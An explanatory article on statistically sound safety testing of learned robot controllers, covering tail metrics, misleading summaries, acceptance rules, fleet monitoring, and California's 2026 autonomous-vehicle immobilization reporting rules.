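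The start conditions show where the results apply. A test in an empty storeroom is weak evidence of how the policy will perform in a crowded corridor. The reason for the time limit helps the manager judge whether a time-out matters. The counts for the four kinds of ending must add up to the number of trials, which makes it hard to leave out a trial unnoticed.

The 40-second row is one point on the curve showing the share of trials still running at each time. A full report should include the whole curve because readers may have their own deadlines. For example, if the robot is allowed to block a fire door for at most 40 seconds, the relevant figure for B is 5%, not 2%.

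The maximum means little without the number of trials. The manager can see from the row for training runs that B's results describe only one policy. The recordings let an outsider judge whether a timed-out robot was slow or stuck.

The fallback row shows how much a good result depends on the fallback. If A took over from B after 40 seconds, as in the earlier example, the time-outs would fall from four to zero, but the form would show ten takeovers.

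Such counts should also record the reason for each event. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), companies testing driverless cars in the state had to report each year, from 2014, how often a safety driver took control. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state has now dropped this rule because the count included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A company with cautious drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. Under the new rule, companies count only takeovers that respond to a system failure.

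### Summaries that hide the tail

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. All of these figures describe the same 200 trials of B.

| Summary | B's result |
|---|---|
| Mean, with time-outs counted as 120 s | 15.9 s |
| Mean, with time-outs dropped | 13.8 s |
| Mean, with the limit cut to 40 s | 13.4 s |
| Interquartile mean | About 12 s |

Cutting the limit to 40 seconds also lowers B's CVaR from 90 seconds to 40, because no trial can now have a higher cost than that, but the robot drives as before. The number of time-outs rises from four to ten, so readers can easily spot the change if the report gives this number next to the CVaR.

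The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For B, that removes all ten bad trials. Even if 50 of the 200 trials timed out, the average would still include only ordinary dockings.

Researchers mostly use the interquartile mean across training runs rather than trials. Flageat and colleagues, for example, ran each policy 256 times and summarised ten training runs by their interquartile mean, using software that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2021. This is sensible for comparing training methods, where one unusual run should not decide the result, but it is a poor way to assess safety. If two of the ten runs produced policies that could not dock, the interquartile mean would leave both out, so a safety report should list every run.

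Flageat and colleagues also propose a score that penalises inconsistency by subtracting a chosen multiple of their median-based measure of spread from the mean return. If B's ordinary dockings all took 12 seconds, that spread would be zero. With time as a negative return, B would score −15.9 and A at most −20, so B would score higher however heavily the team penalised inconsistency.

Picking the best of many policies is harder to detect from the report. Suppose a team trains ten policies that each time out in 2% of trials, and tests each one 200 times. There is about a 60% chance that at least one times out no more than once. If the team reports only that policy, readers will see a time-out rate of 0.5% or less instead of 2%. Vincent and colleagues note that an earlier published method for choosing the least risky controller has this flaw because it does not correct for the number of candidates.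 The report should state how many policies the team tested, including the ones it rejected.

Small tests are a more common problem. Snyder and colleagues wrote in 2026 that tests of robots that handle objects often have only 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. A policy that succeeds in all of 10 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds in all of 60 trials, the rate could be as high as 4.9%.

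### An acceptance rule

An acceptance rule, set before the first trial, defines which results are good enough. Vincent and colleagues build such rules from confidence bounds. The team accepts the policy only if the upper bound, not just the measured value, is below the limit. If the policy's true value is over the limit, the chance of accepting it is then at most the error rate the team chose, such as 5%.

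Suppose the warehouse robot docks ten times a day, and the manager sets these limits.

| Quantity | Limit | Bound for A | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out rate | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 60 s | 57 s | 120 s |
| Hard-failure rate | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

B fails all three limits. A meets the limits on time-outs and CVaR, but no controller could have met the limit on hard failures in 200 trials. Meeting it takes 2,995 trials without a hard failure, or about 17 hours of docking for A. The team should have calculated the number of trials it needed before it started.

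The limits are separate so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. For example, a robot that never moves has no hard failures, but it exceeds the limit on time-outs. Testing three limits does not require a correction like the one for choosing among policies, because a policy has to pass all three tests. A policy that violates one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all three.

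A rule that allows no hard failures also rejects some good policies. Suppose a policy has a hard failure in one trial in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. A test of 2,995 trials would still reject it about 26% of the time. If the team instead plans about 4,740 trials and allows one hard failure, the protection against bad policies is the same, and this policy passes 92% of the time.

The team also has to decide in advance what to do after a failed test. A policy just over the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so repeating the test without changing the policy gives it up to about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

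### From rates to daily counts

A failure rate that is tolerable for one robot may not be tolerable for a fleet. For a robot that docks ten times a day, a hard-failure rate of 0.1% means one failure every 100 days on average. For a fleet that makes 50,000 dockings a day, it means 50 failures a day. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would give that fleet an average of five failures a day and, if failures are independent, ten or more on about one day a month.

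B's 2% time-out rate would mean 1,000 stalled robots a day. A had no time-outs, but the upper bound on its time-out rate is 1.5%, which still allows for about 750 a day.

It is often easier to start from the number of failures people would accept. If the company can tolerate one blocked fire door a month across the fleet, the limit is one in 1.5 million dockings. Showing this by testing alone would take about 4.5 million dockings without a blocked door, or 90 days of the whole fleet's work. The company would do better to make it impossible for the robots to block the door, for example by keeping them out of its corridor.

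### Accepting on the mean, or demanding proof

Accepting a policy on its mean cost can be reasonable when costs add up and no single trial can hurt anyone, because the mean then determines the total. In the large fleet, B would save 4.1 seconds per docking, or 57 robot-hours a day. Estimating the mean also usually takes far fewer trials than estimating the rate of a rare failure.

But the cost has to include everything a stall causes. If a technician spends 20 minutes on each of B's 1,000 daily stalls, that is 333 hours of work a day, far more than B saves. If a stall can injure someone, the company would have to put a price on the injury to include it in a mean. It can avoid this by setting a separate limit.

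The opposite approach is to demand proof that the controller works in every case. A proof covers situations that no test included, and it has no sampling error. Proof matters most where a single failure would be catastrophic, or where the controller will be used so heavily that no feasible test could show a low enough failure rate.

However, a proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, and Vincent and colleagues point out that roboticists rarely have such a model in a usable form. Their bounds require only independent, realistic trials, however complicated the robot is. A proof also can't establish a claim that has exceptions, even if the claim is useful. For example, no controller can dock within 120 seconds if someone leaves a pallet in front of the charger. A proof would have to exclude blocked chargers, and the team would still have to find out how often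 chargers are blocked.

For the docking robot, the best choice is probably to prove that it never exceeds a safe speed near people, a property that depends on a small part of the software, and to use the acceptance rule for time-outs and CVaR.

### Monitoring after release

A large fleet soon produces more data than any test before release. At 50,000 dockings a day, it completes 30,000 in about 14 hours. If none timed out, the upper bound on the time-out rate would fall to one in 10,000, at least for that day's conditions. A company can therefore release a policy to a few sites first and add more as the bound falls.

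Monitoring should report the number of dockings alongside the number of time-outs, as the test does, because otherwise a day with few dockings looks safe. The company should also decide before release how many time-outs will trigger an investigation. If it expects five a day, it could investigate whenever there are 13 or more in a day. That would happen by chance on about one day in 500. If the rate doubled, it would happen on about one day in five, so the company would usually notice within a week. A weekly count would catch smaller increases.

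Some events should trigger a response without any statistics, such as an injury, several robots stalled in the same place, or a site that stops sending its logs. The count should restart after each policy update.

The docking company could partly withdraw B by returning to A at the affected sites or by using B only in storerooms. It should test the rollback before release so that it is less likely to fail in an emergency.

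### What California requires

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report stalls, which the rules call "vehicle immobilizations". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines these as stops in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue. Someone then has to retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

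This is closer to a hard failure than to a time-out. As the definition is worded, most of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would not count, because the car drove on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64. A car that blocked an ambulance for three minutes and then drove away would apparently not count either.

For the stalls that do count, the report is detailed. Companies have to give the time and place, how many minutes the car stood before a human drove it, and how it was finally moved. They also have to state whether it

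- blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station,
- interfered with the scene of an emergency,
- stood on rail tracks, or
- was one of several stalled cars from the same company within 50 metres of each other.

The last item would help reveal shared faults like the one in the blackout. The durations would also let the regulator plot the tail instead of relying on a mean.

Companies that test driverless cars report immobilizations every month. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires quarterly reports once the cars are in regular service. Companies must file a report even if they had no immobilizations, so a missing report cannot be mistaken for a report of zero. They report mileage separately, which lets readers calculate immobilizations per mile. For privately owned cars, however, companies may leave out the date and place of an immobilization.

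The reporting sections set no maximum rate of immobilizations. To get a permit, a company submits a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover functional safety, among other subjects. The California DMV says no single standard covers all of automated driving, so companies explain which standards they used. The main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. A learned policy can stall even when every part works, and that hazard fits better under another required subject, the "safety of the intended function".

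The safety case also has to give the average and maximum delay in communication between the car and its remote assistants. A quantile would be more useful than the maximum, but even adding the number of measurements would help. Other requirements set deadlines. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that staff answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

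The California DMV can respond to a problem by limiting the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or by requiring a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that severe injury will occur before an investigation could finish. The definition includes making a severe injury worse, so it could cover a car that delays an ambulance.

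California used the term in November 2026, when it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways (Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 service areas (listed in Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Under California's rules, a company can ask for a restriction to be lifted once it has submitted data showing how it fixed the problem.
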